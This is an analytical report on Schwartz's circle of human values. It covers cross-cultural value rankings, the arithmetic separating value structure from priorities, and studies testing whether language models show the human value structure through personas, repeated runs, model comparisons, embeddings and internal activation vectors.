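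| Value | Singapore teachers: rank | Distance from norm | US students: rank | Distance from norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2 | 0.0 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Self-direction | 5 | -1.5 | 4 | -0.7 |
| Universalism | 4 | -0.5 | 7 | -1.7 |
| Security | 1 | +1.2 | 6 | -0.4 |
| Conformity | 3 | +0.8 | 5 | +0.4 |
| Achievement | 6 | -0.7 | 2 | +1.7 |
| Hedonism | 8 | -0.8 | 3 | +1.1 |
| Stimulation | 9 | -0.3 | 8 | +0.3 |
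| Tradition | 7 | +1.2 | 9 | +0.3 |
| Power | 10 | +0.2 | 10 | +0.7 |

The Singapore teachers are very conservative compared with the average teacher elsewhere, who rates tradition much lower and self-direction much higher. Their ranking alone looks moderate. They care about safety and the people close to them, with a fair amount of concern for outsiders and some room for independence, and they rank tradition only seventh.

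The American students put benevolence first and power last, as most groups do. This ranking doesn't show that they are especially caring or uninterested in dominance, because their benevolence score is close to the norm and their power score is above it. They also score unusually high on achievement and hedonism and very low on universalism, 1.7 standard deviations below the norm. Schwartz and Bardi conclude that these students care much less about strangers and needy outsiders than is typical.

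The rating differences behind that conclusion are small. The American average for universalism was 3.77, less than half a point below the norm of 4.25 on a nine-point scale. That gap amounts to 1.7 standard deviations because national averages for universalism vary so little. Both groups also correlate at 0.89 with the worldwide average of their set. So a group can agree closely with the shared ranking overall and still differ from it on the values that matter most for describing its culture.

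A more serious objection to reading deviations this way is that comparing two groups' averages on a value requires scalar invariance, which means that people who care equally about the value rate it the same whichever group they belong to. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested for this in their 49 cultural groups and did not find it. They warn that comparing averages across groups could be biased and that publishing norms would be misleading. Their results do support the less demanding form of invariance needed to compare value rankings, with some reservations about power and achievement. They tested the PVQ-RR, not the SVS, so their result does not directly refute the Singapore and American examples. It does mean that a deviation of half a point needs more support than the ratings alone can give.

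### Later evidence on the ranking

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, tested the agreement on a larger scale, with three questionnaires and about 169,000 people. Students and teachers in 67 countries answered the SVS, representative samples in 19 European countries answered the PVQ, and representative samples in 62 countries answered the World Values Survey. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities across countries, and they ruled out differences in how people use rating scales as an explanation. Only conformity varied as one would expect if people took it from their national culture. The African, Fijian and Philippine samples had also departed from the ranking on conformity.

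The most detailed version of the ranking comes from the PVQ-RR. Schwartz and Cieciuch calculated the centred average of each of the 19 values in each group. For each value, the table gives the median of these averages and the range that contains the middle half of the groups.

| Value | Median | Middle half of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.91 |
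| Self-direction: action | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| Self-direction: thought | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.70 |
| Universalism: concern | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.51 |
| Security: societal | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.44 |
| Security: personal | 0.28 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | -0.05 to 0.28 |
| Face | 0.05 | -0.11 to 0.20 |
| Universalism: nature | -0.11 | -0.24 to 0.09 |
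| Stimulation | -0.11 | -0.29 to 0.01 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | -0.16 | -0.34 to 0.04 |
| Humility | -0.21 | -0.33 to -0.10 |
| Conformity: rules | -0.26 | -0.46 to -0.12 |
| Tradition | -0.72 | -0.94 to -0.33 |
| Power: resources | -1.33 | -1.59 to -0.99 |
| Power: dominance | -1.40 | -1.56 to -1.11 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch consider this order similar to the one from 2001, and it is similar at the top and bottom. Averaging the medians of the narrower values gives an approximate order for the original ten, which has a rank correlation of 0.89 with the order in the 13 national samples. Conformity changes most, dropping from fifth to eighth. Differences between the questionnaires or the samples could explain this. Most of the newer samples were convenience samples, and many consisted largely of people in their twenties. The finer division also shows that some parts of universalism matter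 more to people than others. Concern for all people ranks fifth of the 19 values, while protection of nature ranks twelfth.

China is an exception at the top of the ranking. Wang and colleagues' respondents, most of them under 18, put societal security first, caring second and protection of nature third. Dependability, the other half of benevolence along with caring, came only twelfth. The two power values came last in both sexes and every age group. The Chinese order has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the order of the medians above, even though both end with the same two values. Wang and colleagues attribute the high place of security to Chinese culture and the COVID-19 pandemic, but they tested neither explanation. In an earlier Chinese study that they cite, following rules came first and societal security fourth, so the top of the ranking also differs between studies within China.

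Another criticism concerns the use of averages itself. Witte and colleagues (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, sorted respondents to the European Social Survey by the value they most preferred and counted how many fell under each. Universalism was typically the most common first choice, but its share ranged from 32% in Finland to 2% in Lithuania. Depending on the country, 19% to 54% of people had profiles that did not fit the circle well enough to classify. The value at the top of a national ranking may therefore be the first choice of only a minority. Power's position at the bottom depends much less on the method. Even in Russia, where it was most popular, only 1.9% of people preferred it to the other values.

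## Why one can hold without the other

In the earlier example, Ruth put benevolence first and Dan put power first, yet both fitted Schwartz's circle. The calculations below show how far structure and priorities can vary independently in general. They are this report's own and use the ranking from the 13 national samples of Schwartz and Bardi.

### A consistent profile for every peak

Place the ten values evenly round the circle, 36 degrees apart, with power at 0°. Suppose that a person's ratings fall off smoothly with distance from whatever that person cares about most:

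score = A cos(value's angle − peak angle)

The peak angle is the direction on the circle that the person favours, and A is how sharply the person distinguishes between values. A value at the peak scores A, and the value directly opposite scores −A. The ten scores always add up to zero, so the profile is already centred.

Psychologists also arrange vocational interests in a circle. Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2018) fitted the same function to them in *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families*. Their version adds the person's average score and a leftover term for each scale, since real profiles are never perfectly smooth. Without the leftover terms, the correlation between two profiles is the cosine of the angle between their peaks. Benevolence and power are 144° apart, so two such profiles that peak at those values have a correlation of -0.81.

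The table gives both profiles, with A set to 1. Tied values share the average of their places.

| Value | Angle | Shared ranking | Peak at benevolence: score | Rank | Peak at power: score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0° | 10 | -0.81 | 8.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Achievement | 36° | 6 | -1.00 | 10 | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| Hedonism | 72° | 7 | -0.81 | 8.5 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| Stimulation | 108° | 8 | -0.31 | 6.5 | -0.31 | 6.5 |
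| Self-direction | 144° | 2.5 | 0.31 | 4.5 | -0.81 | 8.5 |
| Universalism | 180° | 2.5 | 0.81 | 2.5 | -1.00 | 10 |
| Benevolence | 216° | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | -0.81 | 8.5 |
| Tradition | 252° | 9 | 0.81 | 2.5 | -0.31 | 6.5 |
| Conformity | 288° | 5 | 0.31 | 4.5 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| Security | 324° | 4 | -0.31 | 6.5 | 0.81 | 2.5 |

Daniel and colleagues call a person's values coherent when neighbouring values are similar in importance and opposed values differ. Both profiles meet that definition equally well, and so does a profile with any other peak, because changing the peak angle only rotates the curve around the circle.

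How well a profile agrees with the shared ranking depends entirely on which value it peaks at. The next table gives the rank correlation for each of the ten possible peaks.

| Peak | Rank correlation with the shared ranking |
|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.59 |
| Benevolence | 0.54 |
| Self-direction | 0.34 |
| Tradition | 0.26 |
| Conformity | 0.01 |
| Stimulation | -0.01 |
| Hedonism | -0.26 |
| Security | -0.34 |
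| Achievement | -0.54 |
| Power | -0.59 |

A coherent power-seeker therefore passes a test of structure but fails a test of priorities badly. The exact spacing of the values makes little difference. If tradition and conformity share one of nine evenly spaced positions, as they share a wedge in the original circle, the figure for benevolence becomes 0.52 and that for power stays at -0.59.

Security ranks fourth in most societies, yet a coherent security-seeker scores -0.34, because such a person also rates power highly and puts self-direction last. Tradition ranks ninth, yet a coherent traditionalist scores 0.26, partly because such a person also rates benevolence highly. The highest score for any peak angle is 0.61, for a peak just on the benevolence side of universalism. Perfect coherence therefore rules out agreement as close as the 0.91 that the typical national sample reached in Schwartz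 and Bardi's study.

### Why an uneven ranking does not contradict the circle

A value's position on the circle is a very poor guide to how high most societies rank it. Neighbouring values can rank far apart: benevolence is first and tradition ninth, self-direction is near the top and stimulation eighth, and security is fourth and power last. The best-fitting cosine curve accounts for only 33% of the variance in the ranks. Even that overstates the fit, because a cosine has two adjustable quantities (its height and its peak) and would account for 22% on average if the ten ranks were shuffled at random. When fitted to the average ratings instead of the ranks, the curve accounts for 19% of the variance.

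People rate benevolence much higher than tradition, which is consistent with Schwartz's claim that the two values are compatible. Compatibility concerns how the ratings correlate, and a correlation does not depend on the averages.

Imagine a large group of people with ideal profiles whose peaks are spread evenly round the circle. Every value then has the same average, zero, so the group has no ranking at all. The correlation between any two values works out as the cosine of the angle between them: 0.81 for neighbours, 0.31 for values two steps apart, then -0.31, -0.81 and finally -1 for opposites. That is a perfect circle. Now add a fixed amount to everyone's rating of each value, choosing a different amount for each:

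score = value's average + A cos(value's angle − peak angle)

The correlations do not change, because everyone's rating of a given value has moved by the same amount. But the averages can now be anything, so the same perfect circle can occur with the shared ranking, its exact reverse, or an order with power at the top.

The circle predicts that people who rate benevolence higher than average will also tend to rate tradition higher than average, because neighbouring values share a motivation. The two values need not be equally important. Someone might rate benevolence 5.2 against an average of 4.7, and tradition 3.3 against an average of 2.9, and tradition would still be far down their list.

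A group can also match the human order of priorities without any human-like structure. Suppose that everyone in the group starts from the shared human ranking and that each rating then moves up or down at random, independently of the others. With enough people, the averages reproduce that ranking exactly, but no pair of values is more strongly correlated than any other, so the correlations don't form a circle.

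The formula with averages also shows how much a person's starting point matters. Adding a personal tilt towards power, with A equal to 1, to the average ratings from the national samples raises power from 2.35 to 3.35, which is only enough for eighth place. Security comes first at 5.19, followed by achievement and conformity. Power overtakes benevolence only when the tilt exceeds 1.3 points. No tilt within the questionnaire's nine-point scale puts power first, because security and achievement start much higher and rise almost as fast.

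That may be one reason why Witte's team, in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, found so few people who put power first, only 0.1% in Germany. The team correlated each respondent's ratings with ten ideal profiles, built much like the ones above from distances round the circle, and assigned the respondent to the best-matching profile if the correlation was at least 0.50. Coherent power-seekers exist, but human averages make them uncommon. A language model's ratings may not start from the same averages.

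Witte's team object to averaging for a related reason. An average describes a typical member well when people's profiles are similar, but the circle implies that some people's profiles are nearly opposite. If the shared ranking belonged to one person, it would only narrowly pass the team's threshold. By the correlations in the table above, that person would count as a universalism type, even though benevolence ranks first.

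### What a rank correlation misses

Spearman's rank correlation turns the differences between two orderings into one number. For n values without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the number of places by which a value's rank differs between the two orderings, and Σ is the sum over all the values. With ten values, the bottom of the fraction is 990. We break the tie in the human order by putting self-direction second and universalism third. If power (10th) and achievement (6th) then swap ranks, each moves four places, so Σd² is 16 + 16 = 32 and the correlation is still 0.81. The table shows the effect of larger changes.

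| Change to the human order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Exchange power and achievement | 0.81 |
| Move power up to third, with seven values each dropping one place | 0.66 |
| Move power up to first, with the other nine each dropping one place | 0.45 |
| Exchange power and benevolence | 0.02 |

A score of 0.81 is almost the same as the median of 0.82 for Schwartz and Bardi's student samples, so a respondent who puts power in the middle of the list can look about as human as a typical group of students. The third row is more worrying, because an order with power at the very top scores 0.45, while the coherent self-direction-seeker, who puts power near the bottom, scores only 0.34. Anyone who used the correlation to screen for power-seeking would prefer the order that ranks power first.

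The formula gives every value the same weight. Swapping benevolence and conformity, which are also four places apart, gives 0.81 too, although few people would consider the two swaps equally important. Where a particular value matters, its rank or rating has to be reported alongside the correlation.

Ranks also hide differences in how strongly people hold their values. The average rankings of teachers and students in Schwartz and Bardi's data have a rank correlation of 0.95, yet the two groups' ratings differ significantly on eight of the ten values. Students rate stimulation half a point higher than teachers, and hedonism 0.41 points higher. Schwartz and Bardi expected these differences because teachers are older and more tied to established roles. They use ratings to compare particular groups with the worldwide average, since ranks are less sensitive to group differences.

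### Changing priorities on a stable circle

Real populations show the same separation between structure and priorities as the arithmetic. Borg and colleagues, whose maps showed much the same circle in six European age groups, also used two surveys to study how priorities differ with age. The first was the 2012 European Social Survey, in which 50,408 people aged 15 and over gave complete answers. The second was a 1998 survey of 2,930 residents of Freiburg and Heidelberg in Germany, which used a different questionnaire.

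In a Procrustes comparison, the positions of the values on each age group's map correlated with their positions on the whole sample's map at 0.966 or more in the European survey and 0.960 or more in the German one. But priorities changed considerably with age. The table gives the correlation between age and the centred rating of nine of the values, in their order around the circle.

| Value | European survey | German survey |
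|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Benevolence | 0.12 | -0.13 |
| Tradition | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Conformity | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Security | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Power | -0.12 | -0.12 |
| Achievement | -0.26 | -0.26 |
| Hedonism | -0.26 | -0.47 |
| Stimulation | -0.33 | -0.49 |

Older people care more about tradition and less about stimulation. Along one side of Schwartz's circle of values, from tradition to stimulation, the correlations with age fall or stay level at every step in both surveys. Schwartz predicts this pattern for anything related to values, such as age, voting or an attitude. The association should decline steadily in both directions around the circle, from the value with the strongest positive link to the one with the strongest negative link. The prediction works less well on the other side, where benevolence has a lower correlation with age than universalism does in both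 surveys.

So researchers can learn a good deal from the circle about how people who differ on one value will differ on the rest, but little about which values most people rank highest. In the shared ranking, importance rises and falls unevenly between neighbouring values, while the differences between young and old change fairly smoothly around the circle.

The structure varied slightly with age. Among older people in the German survey, self-direction lay closer to benevolence and universalism. Borg and colleagues suggest that self-direction, for older people, is less about excitement and more about being able to take responsibility for their own lives. Both surveys questioned each person only once, so differences between age groups could reflect when people were born as well as how old they were.

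Studies that follow the same people avoid that problem. Bardi, Lee and colleagues report four such studies in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*. The studies differed in country, language, questionnaire and the time between surveys. The first followed 811 high school students, with an average age of 15, in Germany and neighbouring countries. Across the four studies, when one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall.

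According to Bardi and colleagues, the structure survives because people adjust their priorities in ways that preserve it. They give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. If conformity and self-direction have both recently become more important to the employee, complying and refusing are both uncomfortable. One such conflict may change nothing, but repeated conflicts give the employee a reason to let one of the two values become less important.

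Averages and correlations reflect different kinds of change. A whole group can come to care more about a value while its members keep their order relative to one another. The group's average then rises, but the correlation between the first and second surveys would still show perfect stability. Alternatively, some people can move up and others down, which can leave the average unchanged.

### Structure as a check on the answers

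Schwartz and Bardi used value structure to decide how far to trust a ranking, although structure doesn't show which values come first. Respondents who find the Schwartz Value Survey too abstract still produce an average for each of the ten values. Those averages can always be ranked, so the ranking alone can't show whether the answers meant anything.

Random or confused answers would not produce correlations that group conformity with security and place both opposite self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi therefore checked whether each sample had roughly the value structure that the theory predicts. All 13 national samples did, as did 104 of the other 110. The six exceptions came from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda. They still showed the two broad oppositions, but several of the ten values were not distinct.

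Schwartz and Bardi think unreliable answers partly explain why the six samples agreed poorly with the shared ranking. But other samples with weak agreement passed the check, including the Filipino students, the French and Swiss teachers, and students in Ghana, whose average ratings correlated with the worldwide average at only 0.66. These groups organised their values in the usual way but had different priorities, which the cosine profiles show is possible.

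The check treats a departure from the circle as a sign of poor answers, but people might understand every question and still organise their values differently. Either could explain Strack and Dobewall's finding that the opposition between growth and protection is weak in less developed European countries. Discarding every sample without the expected structure would remove the exceptions and make the circle look more universal than it is. Schwartz and Bardi avoided this by keeping the six samples, and the African ones among them had the same conformity-first order as African samples with a clear structure.

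## Testing a model for the human structure

A language model that gives the same ratings every time has a value profile but no value structure, because structure is a pattern in how ratings vary together. Survey researchers get variation by questioning many people. To look for Schwartz's circle in a model, researchers have to create the variation themselves, and what a circle would mean depends on how they do it. The table lists the four sources of variation they have used.

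| Source of variation | What differs | What a circle would show |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned personas | The character the model plays | The model can work out how one person's values fit together |
| Repeated runs | Random choices in producing an answer | The model's own answers shift in a human pattern |
| Many models | Training and design | Models differ from one another along the same lines as people |
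| Internal activations | The value that a text expresses | The model represents related values in similar ways |

### Measuring the mismatch

Researchers usually make one MDS map from the model's data and another from human data, and then compare the two. In a Procrustes comparison, they move both maps to a common centre. They then rotate, flip and resize the model's map until its values lie as close as possible to the same values on the human map. The mismatch is the sum of the squared distances that remain:

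mismatch = Σ‖h − sRm‖²

Here h is a value's position on the human map, m is its position on the model's map, R is the rotation or flip, s is the change of size, and Σ is the sum over all the values. If the human map is first scaled so that its squared distances from the centre add up to 1, the mismatch equals 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two sets of coordinates after the rotation. The mismatch then runs from 0, for identical maps, to 1.

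Suppose that on the human map universalism, stimulation, power and security form a square, in that order. If the model's map is the same square turned on its side, the mismatch is 0. If power and security are swapped, the correlation after the best rotation is 0.5 and the mismatch is 0.75. A single error matters less when there are more values. On an evenly spaced ring of 19 values, swapping two neighbours gives a mismatch of 0.01, and swapping two values from opposite sides gives 0.37. Randomly placed points average about 0.92, slightly below the maximum, because the best rotation always produces some accidental agreement.

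### Assigned personas

In 2024, Rozen and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to six models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. Each model answered all 57 items in one go, 300 times for each of five prompts. The plain prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four also told the model whom to answer as:

- a person who holds a named value, described in words from a different questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws"
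- a person of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character from a short sketch that the model had written earlier
- a person with a given title and surname

The table gives the mismatch with the human map at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

| Model | Plain prompt | Named value | Demographics | Character sketch | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
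| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 0.16 | none | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Rozen and colleagues mention only shifting and rotating the maps, but all their scores lie between 0 and 1, which is consistent with the usual method, which also scales the maps. If they used that method, GPT-4's map with the plain prompt was no closer to the human one than a random arrangement would be.

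That high mismatch mostly reflects a lack of usable variation in the answers, so it is weaker evidence against a human-like structure than it looks. With the plain prompt at temperature 0, the only deliberate difference between runs was whether they used the male or female version of the questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the models either barely varied their answers or answered inconsistently, rating items for the same value differently. Gemma 2 27B gave some values the same score in every run, so its map could not be made.

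Naming a value worked best for every model at this temperature. To find out why, Rozen and colleagues arranged the 19 scores from each run in the order of the values around the circle, starting from the named value, and averaged the resulting curves. The named value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the values on the far side lowest. A sine wave fitted the curves well. Only Gemma 2 9B behaved differently.

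This is close to the ideal cosine profile described earlier, and such profiles produce a circle of correlations whenever their peaks are evenly spread. The 19 named values are evenly spread because the researchers chose one for each position. The circle therefore adds little to the finding about the curve, which is that a model given one value a character cares about can fill in the other 18 much as a person might.

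That is a real ability, since the prompt mentions only one value. But a psychologist who knew Schwartz's theory could complete the questionnaire for 19 imaginary people, one devoted to each value, and also produce an almost perfect circle. The answers would not show what the psychologist cares about. The models may likewise have learned from human writing how a pious person or a thrill-seeker tends to answer. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models are not individuals with a coherent set of priorities, and that a suitable prompt can make one produce a population of coherent characters. Knowledge of the circle is enough for one use they propose, checking whether a chatbot stays in character.

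The name prompt is a more interesting test because it contains no information about values. At the higher temperature of 0.7, Gemma 2 9B had a mismatch of 0.12 with names alone, almost the same as the 0.11 it had when the prompts named values. Its answers must have varied in a human-like pattern, perhaps because it associates different surnames with different ways of life. The result is not general, since Gemini Pro's mismatch with names was 0.57 at the same temperature.

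These scores come without a range for human groups, so readers cannot tell whether a human group would also score about 0.11 against the average map.

### What the wording alone can produce

The wording of the questionnaire can produce a circle without anyone answering it. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used only the text of the 57 items and did not ask a model to play characters. They put each item through a language model that converts text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

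Raw embeddings of questionnaire items rarely correlate negatively, because the items share so much phrasing. Pellert and colleagues therefore averaged the embeddings of all 57 items and subtracted the average from each one, much as centring removes a person's average rating. They then correlated the results for the 19 values and made an MDS map.

The values formed a ring. Across the 171 pairs of values, correlations in the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with those in Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data. After a Procrustes comparison, agreement with the human map was 0.88 on the horizontal dimension and 0.82 on the vertical one. This corresponds to a mismatch of roughly 0.3, lower than most of the scores for Rozen and colleagues' models when they played characters without a named value. The embeddings also had some of the PVQ-RR questionnaire's weaknesses. For example, the internal consistency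 of humility was low in both the embeddings (0.46) and the human data (0.47).

These figures come from the best of five embedding models. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire may have been in its training data, but they doubt that this matters much. Either way, a circle in a model's ratings is weak evidence that the model holds values, because the meanings of the words are enough to produce one. For stronger evidence, a tester would have to find a closer match to the human structure than the wording alone produces, or a match in something other than answers to these items.

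The same doubt partly applies to people. Someone who rates "being very successful" highly may rate "being ambitious" highly just because the phrases mean similar things. But people's value scores also correlate with their behaviour, which wording alone would not explain. Pellert and colleagues leave open how much of the remaining difference between the embeddings and the human data comes from real differences in what they measure, and how much comes from noise or biased training text.

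Reading comprehension tests are another way to look for the circle in a model. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked which value each text expressed. Across the 20 models they analysed, the first choice was right for 68% of the texts on average, and the right answer was among the first three choices for 89%.

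The models' wrong labels tended to be close to the correct value on the circle. Neighbouring values accounted for 50.9% of the errors, compared with 24.4% if each model had chosen wrong labels at random while keeping its general tendency to favour certain labels. Opposite values accounted for 6.4%, compared with an expected 10.8%. A model can thus show the circular structure in a task that doesn't involve its own preferences.

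Many errors went mainly in one direction, so distance round the circle does not explain them all. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They tended to read concern for everyone as kindness towards particular people. They also mistook tradition for conformity and conformity for security much more often than the reverse, but confused stimulation and hedonism at similar rates in both directions. Some models had extreme tendencies. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for example, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

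The correct labels are open to some dispute. Chetvergov and colleagues kept texts that two language models had labeled the same way and had two people label each one. At least one person agreed with the models' label for 95% of the texts, but both did for only 61%. The eight most consistent confusions remained when the researchers used only the texts on which everyone agreed.

These errors matter for other studies because researchers increasingly use language models to score the values in free text. If the scoring model mixes up neighbouring values, it will give them similar scores, so those scores will correlate even if the text's author doesn't treat the values alike. Part of any circular structure found this way could therefore come from the scoring model's errors.

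### Repeated runs

Running the same prompt many times avoids role-play because the prompt doesn't assign the model a persona. Zheng and colleagues did this with their 140 moral statements on 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, running each model ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7.

Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the same 140 statements into nine columns, from highest to lowest priority. The columns held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements, so people had to make trade-offs and could not put everything at the top. The models ranked all the statements from first to last, and a program divided each ranking into the same nine columns.

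Zheng and colleagues compared the models with a map of how people sorted the statements, rather than with Schwartz's circle. To build this human map, they looked for groups of people who had sorted the statements in similar ways. They found three shared viewpoints, which they called Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Each viewpoint has its own typical sorting, and a statement's places in the three sortings are its coordinates on the map. Leaving out any one person barely changed the viewpoints, but Zheng and colleagues present them as a reference only for this sample and these statements.

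To make a model's map, they used principal component analysis to find the three main ways its ten runs differed, and used each statement's weights on these as its coordinates. They rotated the human map to fit the model's and reported the correlation r between the two, so a higher score here means better agreement. Unrelated maps would score about 0.1 instead of zero, again because of the rotation. The table gives the results at temperature 0, with stability measured as the average correlation between pairs of runs.

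| Model | Stability between runs | Agreement with the human map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.546 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.186 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.794 | 0.174 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.139 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.759 | 0.047 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 1.000 | undefined |
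| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | undefined |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | undefined |

Even the best agreement is low. A correlation of 0.372 corresponds to a mismatch of about 0.86, and no model did better at temperature 0.7. A second measure compares the distances between statements without rotation, and the highest score on it was 0.176.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B have undefined scores because of the original obstacle. Each gave identical rankings in all ten runs, at both temperatures, so there were no differences from which to make a map. Zheng and colleagues rightly count this as neither good nor bad agreement. But a model could therefore reproduce the most common human viewpoint perfectly in every run and still get no score.

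Among the nine models with defined results, the more stable ones also tended to agree less with the human structure (rank correlation -0.75). Zheng and colleagues treat stability as reliability and agreement as validity, and they point out that a model can have either without the other. The negative correlation suggests that high stability may itself lower agreement, because a very stable model differs between runs only in a few small details, and there is no reason to expect those details to resemble the ways people disagree.

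Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the human viewpoints and recorded the best match, which had a median of only 0.143. Models with a better match tended to score lower on the Procrustes comparison, with a correlation of -0.41, so a model can gain on one measure of human-likeness while losing on the other. They take this correlation as a sign that the map captures more than the average ranking.

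Differences between runs are a poor substitute for differences between people. Upbringing and circumstances lead some people to care more about tradition than others do, and they usually still do months later. Two runs of a model differ because the model generates text partly at random. Repeated runs are more like one person filling in the same questionnaire ten times with a few slips each time, and psychologists do not look for value structure in those slips.

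Still, a circle in repeated runs would be impressive, because the prompt would not have suggested it. If a model that rated benevolence higher in one run also rated universalism higher and power lower, its answers would be linked in the same way as changes in people's values over time. Zheng and colleagues' results cannot show whether this happens, because their three viewpoints are not a circle and 35 people are too few to represent human values in general. The prompt's wording also matters. When they rephrased it, GPT-5.1's average rankings correlated across wordings at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

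### Many models

Differences between models are more like differences between people, because each model has its own training. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, compared 33 models. They gave each model 21 prompts like those Rozen and colleagues had used, which tell it to emphasise a particular value. Each of their 693 "subjects" is therefore a combination of a model and a prompt, so some of the structure they found must come from the characters the models were playing.

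Ye and colleagues did not start from Schwartz's list. They collected value words from text that language models had written, such as "equity", "boldness" and "logic", and used another model to score how strongly each subject's free-text answers expressed each one. They then used principal component analysis to group the words that rose and fell together. This gave five groups:

- social responsibility (equity, empathy, teamwork)
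- risk-taking (challenge, boldness, adventure)
- rule-following (order, responsibility, prudence)
- self-competence (confidence, achievement, recognition)
- rationality (objectivity, logic, reliance on evidence)

Four of these resemble Schwartz's wider groups: social responsibility (self-transcendence), risk-taking (openness to change), rule-following (conservation) and self-competence (self-enhancement). Rationality has no clear counterpart, though chatbots' answers could plausibly differ in it. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. The five groups could be arranged in a circle, with risk-taking and rule-following on opposite sides.

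Ye and colleagues then tested how well different groupings explained the scores. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90, their five groups scored 0.68, Schwartz's four wider groups 0.56 and the ten values 0.23. They conclude that their system captures models' values better. But all three fit poorly by the usual standard, and on another index (RMSEA, where lower is better) their system did slightly worse than the other two, at 0.12 compared with 0.10 and 0.11.

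The comparison also puts Schwartz's theory at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues assigned their own value words to his categories by similarity of meaning instead of using items he had written and tested. Their method looks for separate groups, which does not suit Schwartz's continuum of values. Their result is good evidence that some of the main differences between models' answers are not found among people, but weaker evidence on whether the circle itself is missing. A cleaner test would use one profile from each of many models, with no assigned characters. Even then, the models would be less independent than people in a survey, because many learn from much the same text and some are successive versions of one another.

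### Inside the model

Researchers can also skip questionnaires and look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They compare the activations for texts that express a value with those for texts that do not. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space, called a value vector. Researchers then use the angle between two vectors in place of a correlation, with similar directions corresponding to neighbouring values and opposed directions to conflicting ones.

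In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found vectors for the ten values in Llama-2-7b-chat. Values from the same wider group tended to have similar vectors, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. But the vector for security was close to the one for self-direction, which is on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. The researchers conclude that the model has some understanding of how values are related, though parts of it conflict with the human pattern, and that the model doesn't have a consistent set of values itself.

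An unusual position can also come from the example texts. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for examples of security, many concerned digital or financial security, and the vector partly captured those topics. So they wrote matched pairs that kept the same setting and changed only the value. This reduced the problem but may not have removed it. In a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the words most associated with the improved security vector still included "installing", which has more to do with software than safety. Security and self-direction could therefore be close because of how the model represents them or because of which examples the researchers used.

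Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether a model expresses a value the same way unprompted as when it is told to. They collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, once without a value instruction and once with one, and calculated a vector for each value in each condition. They then split each pair of vectors into a shared axis, the direction the two have most in common, and a difference axis, which captures the contrast between them.

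In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shared axes for the ten values formed clusters that matched Schwartz's wider groups, and a flat map captured 72.5% of the variation among those axes. This result is better evidence than a circle from role-play alone, because the shared axes also reflect answers that the model gave without any value instruction. The difference axes did not form a circle.

The fit to the theoretical circle was moderate. Han and colleagues report an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four wider groups. If they used one point for each group, random placement would give an average R² of 0.5, so their finding that the ten separate values also matched better than chance is more convincing than the group result. A language model decided which answers expressed which value, and it may have confused neighbouring values, which could have brought some of the vectors closer together.

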